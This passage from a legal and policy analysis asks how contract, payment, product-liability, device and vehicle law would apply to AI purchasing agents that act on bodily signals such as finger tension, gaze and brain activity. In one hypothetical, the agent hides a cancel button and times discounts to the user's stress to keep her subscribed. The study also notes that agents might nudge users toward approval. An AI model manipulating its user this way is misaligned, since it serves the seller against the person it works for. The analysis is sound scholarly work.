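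Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the original's general duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and relies more on notices, explanations of adverse results and opportunities for human review. It applies to a list of "consequential decisions" that closely resembles California's but adds insurance and essential government services.

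Buying a jacket is on neither list. Adding purchases would help only a little, because these laws assume that an organization controls something a person wants, such as a job or a loan, and uses a machine to decide whether she gets it. A purchasing agent instead decides on her behalf what to request, accept and pay for, and in the jacket example nobody was deciding whether to let her have the jacket.

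The laws may not help even when the agent's action concerns something on the list. Suppose the woman asks the agent to apply for an apartment. It infers from her voice that she is hesitating and holds the application until someone else takes the apartment. She has lost a home, the kind of loss legislators had in mind, but no landlord has made a decision about her. She could argue that the agent's delay resulted in a denial of housing, but the company would answer that it had no housing to provide or deny.

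California's definition of financial services includes transmitting funds, but a court would probably apply it to a provider that blocks a user's transfers, not to an agent that makes too many. An agent that charges a user's account for a jacket doesn't decide whether she may use a payment service.

These laws also assess each decision separately. An agent that makes one unwanted $140 purchase a week costs its user $7,280 a year if she returns nothing. That might hurt her more than being refused a small loan, but the yearly total doesn't make any of the 52 purchases a significant decision.

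The agent's conduct on Thursday falls even further outside the California rules, which exclude advertising from significant decisions. Hiding the cancel button also doesn't provide or deny anything on the rules' list of such decisions. She could opt out of automated decisions about a mortgage, but these rules give her no right to opt out of discounts timed to her stress.

Another of the agency's requirements does apply to the inference itself. A business must assess the risks before using consumers' personal information to train technology that recognizes emotions. The device company would have to do this if it trained its decoder to recognize stress from customers' voices. Like the assessment requirements in Connecticut and Delaware, this one sets no maximum error rate.

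### Could federal law override these measures?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state statute, so the government must persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and, WilmerHale reports, endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation.

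Congress could override the state laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have enacted one since. The employment laws are therefore still due to take effect in 2027, though a successful lawsuit could also change that.

A federal ban on state AI regulation would probably apply to AB 1883, because the bill was narrowed after April to tools that use AI. The April version covered surveillance tools in general, which would have made it easier to defend as an ordinary labor law. However, the bill's exemption for federal contracts removes one likely source of conflict with existing federal requirements.

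SB 947 and Colorado's law would also be vulnerable to a ban on state AI laws, because both single out automated decisions. The ban might not affect Vermont's list of rights, which concerns neurotechnology and doesn't mention AI. The proposed SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill, is more of a threat to the state laws on neural data than to limits on firing workers by algorithm.

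## Do medical, vehicle and machine rules already govern action on bodily signals?

These rules already apply where a wrong action could injure someone. An automatic insulin pump measures a person's blood glucose and changes her dose without anyone approving the change, and a company must pass a regulatory review before selling one in the United States or the EU. New cars in the EU must warn a driver who seems to be falling asleep. Such rules limit what a system may do and require ways to stop it, which privacy laws mostly don't. But each covers a narrow class of products, and nearly all of the rules exclude the woman's wristband and glasses.

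### Closed loops in medicine

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises makers of devices that measure something in a patient's body and automatically deliver energy or a substance to control it. One example is an anesthesia machine that adjusts drug flow in response to the patient's EEG. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it must show another way that its device meets the law.

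The FDA asks manufacturers to look for hazards in the patient, the device and the people operating it. The same dose affects patients differently, and one patient's response can change after a meal or another drug. Sensors pick up noise, and a supplier may change a part. Operators may come to trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to do the task themselves.

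A closed loop that works well can also hide a problem. If a device keeps raising a drug dose to hold a patient's blood pressure steady, the blood-pressure alarm never sounds, and staff may not notice that the patient is getting worse. The FDA therefore recommends that the display show how much the device has delivered.

How accurate a sensor must be depends on what the device does with the reading, so a sensor that is adequate for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough to control a pump. Sometimes the sensor measures only a substitute for what matters. A device that gives oxygen to newborns, for instance, may have to rely on a pulse oximeter because continuous blood tests aren't practical. The manufacturer then has to establish how closely the oximeter readings agree with blood tests in the intended patients. A company that treats a long look as a substitute for a decision to buy would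 find it hard to establish how closely the two agree.

The guidance also recommends several safety features:

- **Limits on delivery.** The device can cap each dose, the total over time and the speed of any change. A machine that mixes oxygen with anesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, roughly its share of ordinary air.
- **A fallback mode.** If a sensor comes loose, a drug pump might switch to a fixed rate and tell the operator why. It must not get in her way if she takes over.
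- **A log.** The device should record its adjustments, mode changes and human interventions so that an investigator can find the cause of an accident.
- **Worst-case testing.** The manufacturer should test the finished device with noisy sensors, failed parts and unusual patients, and check that operators can respond in time.

The rules give less attention to some of the hardest cases. The FDA gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss it with the agency. It also warns that implants may raise further issues, such as the effects of long-term use.

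A separate FDA document, *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021), covers laboratory tests and clinical study design for implants. The FDA's announcement, *Final Guidance and Webinar*, explained that laboratory testing can show that a company has reduced the risks before it begins a study in people. Digital Watch's *US Food and Drug Administration issues guidance on brain-computer interfaces* reports that the recommendations cover electrical safety, long-term compatibility with blood and nerve tissue, and attention to human factors throughout the design. The FDA issued the guidance five years before Neuralink connected an implant to an AI agent, so it had little reason to consider an implant that could send an email its user hadn't intended.

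### A brain implant that adjusts itself

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current all day, although the patient's symptoms ease as each dose of medicine takes effect and return as it wears off. An adaptive stimulator also uses its electrodes to record beta waves, a brain rhythm that weakens when the medicine is working and strengthens when it wears off, and adjusts the current to match.

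Medtronic (2025) announced European approval for an adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) system in January 2025. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) dates US approval to February 20. The ADAPT-PD trial had already tested two ways of controlling the system's current. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* explains that one mode uses a single threshold and reacts quickly to long bursts of beta waves. The other uses an upper and a lower threshold and changes the current slowly as the medicine takes effect and wears off. In the slower mode, the clinician sets an onset time of 1.2 to 2 seconds, which the designers chose to prevent false detections.

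Helen Bronte-Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). They enrolled people who were already stable on continuous stimulation and compared each person's results on continuous and adaptive stimulation. They measured how long symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. Most of those on adaptive stimulation met the trial's performance goal, which the researchers had set relative to continuous stimulation. The trial was open-label, so participants knew which treatment they were getting, and their expectations may have affected what they reported.

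The results also depend on which patients the analysis includes. A later review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, points out that the analysis left out 33.8% of the 68 people enrolled, because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals weren't clear enough. Forty-three people chose to stay on it, which is 63% of those enrolled but nearly all of the 45 who reached the evaluation. Adaptive stimulation did better than continuous stimulation in roughly 45% to 65% of patients, depending on the mode, and doctors can't yet reliably predict which patients will benefit.

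It seems to have been safe for those who could use it. Medtronic counted 17 side effects from stimulation in 13 of the 45 people, none of them serious. EMJ's *Personalised Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* reports that almost all resolved during setup and that no serious device complications arose in ten months of follow-up.

In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients rated their symptoms at home during two weeks of each treatment. Their overall well-being improved on average, and six stayed on the adaptive mode. Interference in the recording sometimes made the device wrongly adjust the current in a patient's brain, which is the medical counterpart of a false activation.

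ADAPT-PD mainly tested whether patients did well when the device acted on beta waves. How accurately beta waves reveal symptoms mattered only insofar as it helped patients do well. A similar trial of the purchasing agent would measure whether its users ended up with things they wanted and kept, and would count the people who gave up during setup. The companies could not pass it just by reporting how often the decoder recognizes a pinch.

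### European device law and its link to the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places implants like Medtronic's in class III, its highest-risk class. That class also includes treatment devices that measure the patient and largely determine treatment from the result, with closed-loop systems given as an example in the regulation. An independent body must examine the design and clinical evidence before the manufacturer can sell the device. The manufacturer must then monitor the device in use and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

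The AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply from August 2028 to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside assessment. The European Union kept this arrangement for medical devices when it amended the Act in July 2026, but told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where manufacturers may skip duties that device law already covers equally well.

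Medtronic's stimulator might not count as AI under the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The stimulator nearly fits that description, since it compares a signal with thresholds set by a clinician. Device law still applies, however simple the software is, because it depends on the product's medical purpose and risks.

### Where device review stops

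A product's intended purpose largely determines whether the FDA reviews it. In January 2026 the agency replaced its 2019 policy on wellness products with *General Wellness* (2026), but AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that the core policy hasn't changed. If a company sells a product only for general wellness and it poses little risk, the FDA generally doesn't enforce the device rules against it. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that Congress excluded wellness software from the definition of a medical device, whereas wellness hardware escapes review only because the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, a choice it could reconsider without new legislation.

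Earlier versions of the policy mainly covered activity and lifestyle measurements. The new version clarifies when wearables that measure the body without piercing the skin can also qualify, but Covington thinks it leaves ambiguities that may be hard to resolve in practice.

For example, a company can probably sell an EEG headband that plays sounds to promote better sleep without FDA review, but it would need the agency's permission to sell the same headband as a treatment for insomnia. Both versions would run the same closed loop, but no one outside the company would have checked the wellness version's fallback mode or limits.

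Rules are stricter for devices that stimulate the brain electrically. The FDA's 2019 general wellness policy for low-risk devices gave a neurostimulation product sold to improve memory as an example of something too risky to qualify. The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further by covering equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if the maker claims no medical purpose. That provision doesn't cover sounds played to a sleeping person.

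A wristband sold to control a computer doesn't need the wellness policy, because it has no health purpose. The same band would probably be a medical device if a company marketed it to restore computer access to people with paralysis, and the company would then have to show that it works for them. A competitor selling an identical band for general use could connect it to a customer's bank account without any device review.

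### Warning a drowsy or distracted driver

Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to have a system that warns drowsy drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the technical requirements. The system mainly monitors steering and the car's position in its lane, and the manufacturer may add physiological measurements as secondary evidence. It must warn drivers by the time they reach level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") on a nine-point sleepiness scale.

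Manufacturers have to test a drowsiness detection system with at least ten drivers, in a simulator or on the road. The drivers rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes, though the manufacturer may use another measure, such as EEG. To pass in a simulator, the system must on average detect more than 40% of drowsy episodes. On an open road, 35% is enough. The Commission explained that it wanted a realistic target for a relatively immature technology.

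There is no numerical limit on false alarms. A system that warned every driver constantly would detect every drowsy episode and pass this part of the test, though it would breach a general duty to minimize errors. The lenient standard makes some sense because the system only gives a warning, which an alert driver can ignore. She can mute the warning until she next starts the car, but she can't switch off the monitoring. If the system fails, it must display a constant warning.

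The regulation also requires the system to work without biometric information, including facial recognition, in normal operation. The system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs, and must operate "within a closed-loop system". Here the phrase apparently means that the data should stay inside the system, which differs from its engineering meaning. A carmaker would therefore have trouble justifying sending drowsiness scores to an insurer.

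Separate rules have required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. Distraction systems usually watch the driver's eyes and face. The text published by the Council of the European Union permits cameras but forbids the system to identify the driver, and limits recording and retention in the same way. These rules show that lawmakers can let a machine use a person's gaze for one purpose and restrict what else is done with the data. In March 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum considered draft international versions of both sets of rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

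### Stopping an impaired driver

The United States has chosen a much stronger intervention but hasn't been able to carry it out. A 2021 law told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. It can monitor the driver's performance, measure the driver's blood alcohol or do both.

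The final rule was due on November 15, 2024. Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, complained that the deadline had passed without action. NHTSA told Congress in February, in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), that it still intended to issue a rule, but gave no date. It had found no product on the market that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. The requirement survives for now. The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* reports that the House rejected an attempt to block its funding in January 2026, and CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that a repeal bill was still in committee.

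The case for the technology is strong. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all traffic deaths. The main difficulty is that sober trips vastly outnumber drunk ones. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. Suppose a system judged 99.9% of sober trips and 99.9% of impaired trips correctly:

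- Impaired trips blocked: 127 million × 0.999 = about 127 million
- Sober trips blocked: 226.9 billion × 0.001 = about 227 million
- Share of blocked trips that were sober: 227 / (227 + 127) = about 64%

The 227 million figure is rough because the two estimates behind it come from different years. NHTSA says that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, which is well below 227 million, but it doesn't show how it got that range. With either figure, the problem is the same one that made 13% of the wristband's actions unintended, on a much larger scale.

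The right response also depends on whether the car is already moving. Refusing to start is probably safe, although it could strand a sober person who needs to reach a hospital. Stopping in a highway lane could cause a crash. NHTSA is studying what the car should do in each situation and how to test the sensors. To test one type of sensor, it has built a prototype that imitates the breath of someone who has been drinking.

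### Machines that work near people

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers products such as industrial robots. It replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027, according to FEES's *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*.

One of its requirements is that machines with self-evolving behavior and some autonomy must, where relevant, respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. Grammatically, these gestures and expressions appear to be the machine's own, so the clause does not seem to require it to interpret people's. For example, a robot might turn toward a worker and say that it is about to lift a box. The same clause requires the machine to communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why".

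A robot still has to sense people to respond to them properly. But a manufacturer that designs it to infer a worker's frustration could violate the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, unless the safety exception applies.

The rules on controls bear more directly on bodily signals. Where there is a hazard, a control may take effect only through a deliberate action. If one control can do several things, the machine must clearly display the action it will perform and, where necessary, require confirmation. A machine may generally start only when someone voluntarily operates a control, but in automatic mode it may start by itself if this creates no danger. The stop control takes priority over the start control.

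Suppose a factory used the wristband to operate a robotic arm. A pinch could count as a deliberate action, but a slight tension in the fingers could not. If the decoder classified the worker's grip on a wrench as a pinch, the manufacturer would have to prevent that error from starting a dangerous movement. The regulation also forbids autonomous machines to go beyond their defined task and movement space. The machines must be able to record data on certain safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. People must be able to correct the machines at all times.

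None of this protects the woman when she shops, because the regulation generally defines machinery as having at least one moving part and excludes most information technology, audio and video equipment.

In July 2026 the EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act. The Commission must write these additions so that they apply by August 2, 2028, and they must reflect the AI Act's rules on testing, oversight, logs and reports of serious incidents. Until the additions apply, robot manufacturers will have to follow the regulation's existing rules on controls and autonomy.

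### Applying these safeguards to a purchasing agent

The regimes that already have detailed rules share much of their structure, although they differ in how demanding they are.

| | FDA closed-loop guidance | EU drowsiness rules | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hazards from patient, device and use | A defined level of sleepiness | Manufacturer's risk assessment |
| Error testing | Worst-case conditions | At least ten people; minimum detection rate | Errors and faults must not create danger |
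| Limits on action | Caps on dose, total and rate | Warning only | Defined task and movement space |
| Override | Operator can take over | Driver can mute warnings | Stop has priority over start |
| Failure | Fallback mode | Constant failure warning | No unexpected start |
| Records and reports | Device log; separate law requires injury reports | Only data needed to function | One-year log; incident rules due by August 2028 |

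A rule that only a deliberate action may trigger a payment would have stopped the jacket purchase, and so would showing the intended action and asking for confirmation. A delay like the one in Medtronic's stimulator would not have stopped it, because the shopper looked at the jacket for six seconds.

Limits on the total would help with repeated errors, because her $150 setting caps the size of each purchase but not the number of purchases. Under the FDA's approach, the agent would also have a weekly maximum and would stop to ask after several orders in quick succession. A log and a duty to report unintended purchases would let a regulator see how often they happen, even if each customer returned the goods without complaining.

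Failing safely is also easier for a shopping agent than for most medical devices or cars. A pump or car that suddenly stops may harm the patient or cause a crash. When a signal is doubtful, a shopping agent can buy nothing, and the user can order the jacket tomorrow. Its maker therefore has less excuse for acting on such a signal. But someone who speaks through an implant loses her voice if the system shuts down, so her device needs a fallback that still lets her call for help.

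These safeguards do not legally bind the two companies, mainly because safety regulators deal with injury and physical damage, not financial losses such as a $140 charge. A legislature could extend the safeguards to financial loss without inventing new ones.

These rules would do less about the hidden cancel button. Medical regulators can check whether a device controls blood glucose safely because everyone agrees that controlling it is good for the patient. On Thursday the agent was working to keep her subscribed, which was good for the seller. It could have pursued that goal with an accurate sensor, a complete log, a reliable fallback mode and no technical errors.

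## Who is responsible when the system acts on something the person did not intend?

When the agent buys a jacket that the shopper never decided to buy, the shopper, her bank, the shop, or one of the two companies behind the system has to bear the $140 loss. Which of them bears it may depend on what went wrong.

- **Misreading:** She had no wish to buy. She was thinking of her sister, and the decoder took her long look and tense fingers for desire.
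- **Passing impulse:** For a second she did want the jacket, and her fingers showed it. Given a moment, she would have thought better of it.
- **Gap-filling:** She pinched to buy the jacket, her size was sold out, and the agent chose a larger one.

The decoder made an error only in the misreading case. In the impulse case, it detected her impulse correctly, but the system treated a wish as a decision. In the gap-filling case, she gave a real command, and the agent added a detail she hadn't specified. In every case, the shop receives a paid order in her name.

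### Is the order her act?

American contract law on this question starts from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was her act. The official comments count the acts of her "electronic agent", a program that works without anyone reviewing each step, as her own. Their example is a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock information falls within certain limits. Because the program is a tool, the person using it is generally responsible for the results.

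The shopper could object that the owner of the stock computer chose its limits, whereas the second company chose the 0.80 threshold. The comments mention the person "operating or programing the machine", which describes that company at least as well as it describes her. But she set up the agent and gave it access to her account, and the shop had no way to know about the threshold. A court would probably attribute the order to her, at least in a dispute with the shop.

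Section 14 recognizes a contract between a person and a machine when the person does something she is free to refuse and knows, or has reason to know, will complete the transaction. The pinch for the running shoes meets that description, but tensing her fingers doesn't, because she had no reason to know that it would buy anything. But the section also lets two programs form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machines, so her decision to set up the agent can substitute for a decision about the jacket.

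No company appears to sell an agent that buys things based on a wish inferred from biometric or physiological signals, and no court appears to have decided whether such a signal counts as the person's act. The official comments to the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act anticipate programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to adapt the Act's definition of an electronic agent to them.

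### When the chance to correct an error matters

Section 10 protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website. She can cancel the order if the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the shop promptly and return the goods, and she can't have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but the right doesn't apply if a confirmation screen gave her the chance to correct the error.

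The rule fits the jacket purchase badly. The software misread the shopper, so the error wasn't hers. Under the comments, that is a system error, governed by the ordinary law of mistake. She also didn't deal with the shop's machine herself, since her agent did. And the shop's checkout page probably did have a confirmation step, which the agent completed in a fraction of a second. The Act doesn't settle whether an opportunity given to a customer's software counts as one given to the customer.

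The law of mistake offers her little help. An American court will generally release a mistaken party from a contract only if the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop selling a jacket at its normal price has no reason to suspect a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court examined what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and refused to excuse the losing side on the ground of mistake.

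### Rules for unexpected actions

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonize trade law across countries, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent this attribution. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the person need not know of the individual operation and that the person's state of mind doesn't matter for attribution.

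Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the shop could not rely on the purchase if the shopper could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. In the misreading case, she might well meet the first condition but would usually fail the second, because the shop sees an ordinary order. If the second company sent her score with the order, such as "wants this item, 0.82, no command given", the shop would have trouble claiming it didn't know. The Model Law also leaves consumer protection law intact, so a country could give her stronger rights.

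The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, would go further. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes its model rules on digital assistants for consumers. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions can be attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that this is unfair to traders, who can't foresee how a customer's software will behave. The objection has some force for a small shop, though the shop could recover its loss from the assistant's supplier if the law allowed that.

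Much depends on how a rule defines "unexpected". *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for contracts between businesses, offers three definitions. Under one, an action is unexpected if it departs from the parameters the user set. The $140 jacket was within the shopper's $150 limit, so this definition would not help her with the misreading. It might help her with the larger size, if she had told the agent her size. Under another, an action is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, which would probably cover both problems. Under the remaining one, an action is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the parties' own contract, which favors whoever writes the contract.

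EU law may already protect her. When a consumer orders online, the shop's site must get her to explicitly acknowledge that she is taking on an obligation to pay. Otherwise, the contract doesn't bind her. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, considers it unresolved whether an agent can acknowledge this for her. If it can't, she would not be bound by the jacket purchase or by her intentional purchase of the shoes, which seems to protect her too much.

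The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act might settle some of this. According to Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, the Act was proposed on November 11, 2026, and includes an article on consumer contracts that AI agents make. It would add control settings for consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

### Did she authorize the payment?

The shopper's bank may owe her a refund even if the shop doesn't. US law limits what consumers lose through unauthorized payments, typically to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains. These limits don't protect her if the payment counts as authorized.

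For bank transfers and debit cards, Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) interprets Regulation E as presuming that payments are authorized once a consumer gives an agent her credentials, even if the agent exceeds what she intended. The regulation treats someone who lends his card to a relative and is unhappy with the bill in the same way. On that interpretation, the bank owes her nothing for the misreading, the impulse or the larger size. She can only prevent future charges, by telling the bank that the agent may no longer pay from her account.

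Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) finds no clear framework in the regulation for an agent that orders the wrong item. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that banks can also be liable for "incorrect" transfers. But this argument looks weak, because a bank that sent $140 to the shop the agent named has carried out its instructions correctly.

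For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether the person who made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its actual authority. The shopper may do better by refusing the parcel, because a charge for goods that a customer hasn't accepted can be a billing error. Her card company would then have to investigate, no matter who authorized the payment.

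The EU's current payment directive treats a payment as authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. For most online payments, the bank must also check her identity using two independent elements out of something she knows, something she has and something she is. It must link this check to the specific amount and recipient, often by sending a prompt to her phone that names the shop and the sum. The prompt is meant to stop thieves, but it would also have stopped the jacket purchase. Banks may skip the check for small payments and for some larger ones they judge low-risk, and an agent that works smoothly will depend on these exemptions.

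Bodily signals can serve as part of this check. In 2019 the European Banking Authority accepted heart rate and patterns of body movement as "something she is" if they identify the customer. The wristband could therefore help to prove that the shopper was wearing it when the agent paid, but not that she wanted to pay. Her heartbeat identifies her just as well when she is hesitating, so a bank would be wrong to treat the check as consent.

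Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) lists authorization, customer authentication and liability among the open questions for agents in Europe. A new Payment Services Regulation will replace part of the current law, and Sartor and Orban expect companies to have to comply from the first half of 2028 (*Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, 2026). Under the political deal behind it, a payment that a fraudster initiates or manipulates will count as unauthorized, according to TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud*. This might help a customer whose agent obeyed hidden instructions on a criminal's website. It probably wouldn't help a customer when an honest company's decoder misreads a twitch, because no fraudster is involved.

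### When the system is a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. An injured person could therefore claim against the company that made the decoder as well as the one that made the wristband. The directive also helps users who can't see how the decoder interpreted their signals, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply.

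But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files, so it does not compensate a purely financial loss like the $140. If the agent had taken the same twitch as an instruction to delete the shopper's family photographs, she might have a claim for their loss. If it had ordered a meal containing nuts and she had an allergic reaction, she could claim for the injury, though the company would argue that she should have read the label.

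US product liability is mostly state law, and its application to software is less settled. Courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims proceed against Character.AI over alleged design defects in its chatbot app. Most states also bar product liability claims for purely financial loss, which leaves the buyer to rely on her contract, which the companies wrote.

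Bhattacharjee and colleagues would instead place duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on AI systems that interpret brain data, like the duties of doctors and lawyers, because users can't check how such a system reads them. If the companies owed the shopper a duty of loyalty, they would breach it by setting the threshold low to earn more commission, even if no one was physically injured. The same reasoning applies to a wristband whose readings she can't inspect. No legislature appears to have adopted the proposal.

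### Crime without a movement, or without a will

An AI agent that can send messages could send a criminal threat that the person did not intend. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, makes criminal liability depend on conduct that includes a voluntary act. It defines an act as a bodily movement and does not count reflexes or convulsions as voluntary.

Bodily signals can separate the two parts of this definition, movement and voluntariness. The shopper's fingers moved, though perhaps not voluntarily, while a paralyzed man who composes a threat through an implant and means to send it acts voluntarily without moving. Steinert and colleagues observe in *Doing Things with Thoughts* (2019) that a motionless person might be acting. In *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2019), Bublitz and colleagues ask whether brain-computer interfaces leave gaps in which nobody is responsible.

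Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue in *When Thinking is Doing* (2020) that the law should mostly treat actions through a brain-computer interface (BCI) as ordinary actions, and widen the idea of a "willed bodily movement" to include them. It would be absurd to excuse someone who deliberately sent a threat through a BCI just because he didn't move his hands. Rainey et al. add that users may have less control over these devices and be less able to foresee the results, which can affect how much blame they deserve.

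The harder question is which event counts as the person's conduct. Thompson's *Committing Crimes with BCIs* (2021) considers the firing of the neurons, the mental state, and the electrical activity in the device as candidates. If firing neurons were enough, an angry sentence that passed through someone's mind could become criminal conduct because a decoder picked it up. To prevent that, the law would need to require that the person was trying to operate the device. A passing impulse would then not be a voluntary act, however accurately the implant decoded it.

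A user who did not intend a movement might still be at fault for using the device at all. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures. Similarly, someone who uses a robotic arm next to a child, knowing that his decoder controls it erratically, could be negligent if it hurts the child. No court appears to have decided a criminal case about an action carried out through a brain-computer interface.

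### What confirmations, logs and cancellations can prove

A dispute about intent usually comes down to evidence, and the safeguards that prevent mistakes also produce some.

| | Misreading | Passing impulse | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| She confirmed the order | Strong evidence that she wanted it | Weaker evidence if she had no time to reconsider | Evidence only for details that she saw |
| The log | May show an ambiguous signal | Shows a real signal but no command | Shows that the agent chose the size |
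| She canceled at once | Supports her account | Supports her account, but also fits regret | Supports her account if she objects to the size |

A confirmation therefore protects the companies as well as the shopper. If she approves a screen that shows the jacket, the size and the price, she will find it very hard to argue later that the purchase wasn't hers. Companies may be tempted to collect approvals for that reason alone. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies 22 agent systems and warns that agents might subtly nudge users toward approval.

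The same study recommends a visible record of an agent's plans and actions, but cautions that the reasons an agent displays may not match the process that produced its behavior. For a decoded signal, the record should also include the decoder's original estimate, the threshold and any detail the agent added. Google's payment protocol creates part of this record. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes the protocol's Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate as cryptographic signatures that tie a transaction to what the consumer specified. These signatures make later tampering easy to detect, but if the specification came from a decoder's misreading, the signed record would contain that error.

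A right to cancel a purchase avoids the argument about intent. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days for any reason, as BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, so the shopper could return the jacket without proving that she didn't mean to buy it. In the United States, her right to return it would generally depend on the shop's policy. The EU right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, which are among the first things companies want agents to book.

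### When confirming is the hard part

Constant confirmation could defeat the purpose of the technology for some disabled users. A shopper who can use their hands can approve a purchase in a second, but someone who communicates through an implant may have to produce another decoded sentence, which the system may also get wrong. A law that required constant confirmation only from BCI users would make purchases harder for them than for people who buy with one click.

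One answer is to scale confirmation to the stakes. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the system has understood the user correctly, *C* is the harm from a mistake, and *k* is what it costs her, in time and effort, to answer a question. If answering would catch every mistake, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *k*, or *C* > *k* / (1 − *p*).

If the decoder is right 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), a user who values the effort of answering a confirmation question at 10 cents should want to be asked whenever a mistake would cost more than $2. A user who finds answering as burdensome as losing $2 should want to be asked only when a mistake would cost more than $40. But if this second user's decoder is right only 80% of the time, her threshold falls to $10. People who find confirmation hardest may also have the least reliable signals, so simply exempting them from it would expose them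 to more mistakes.

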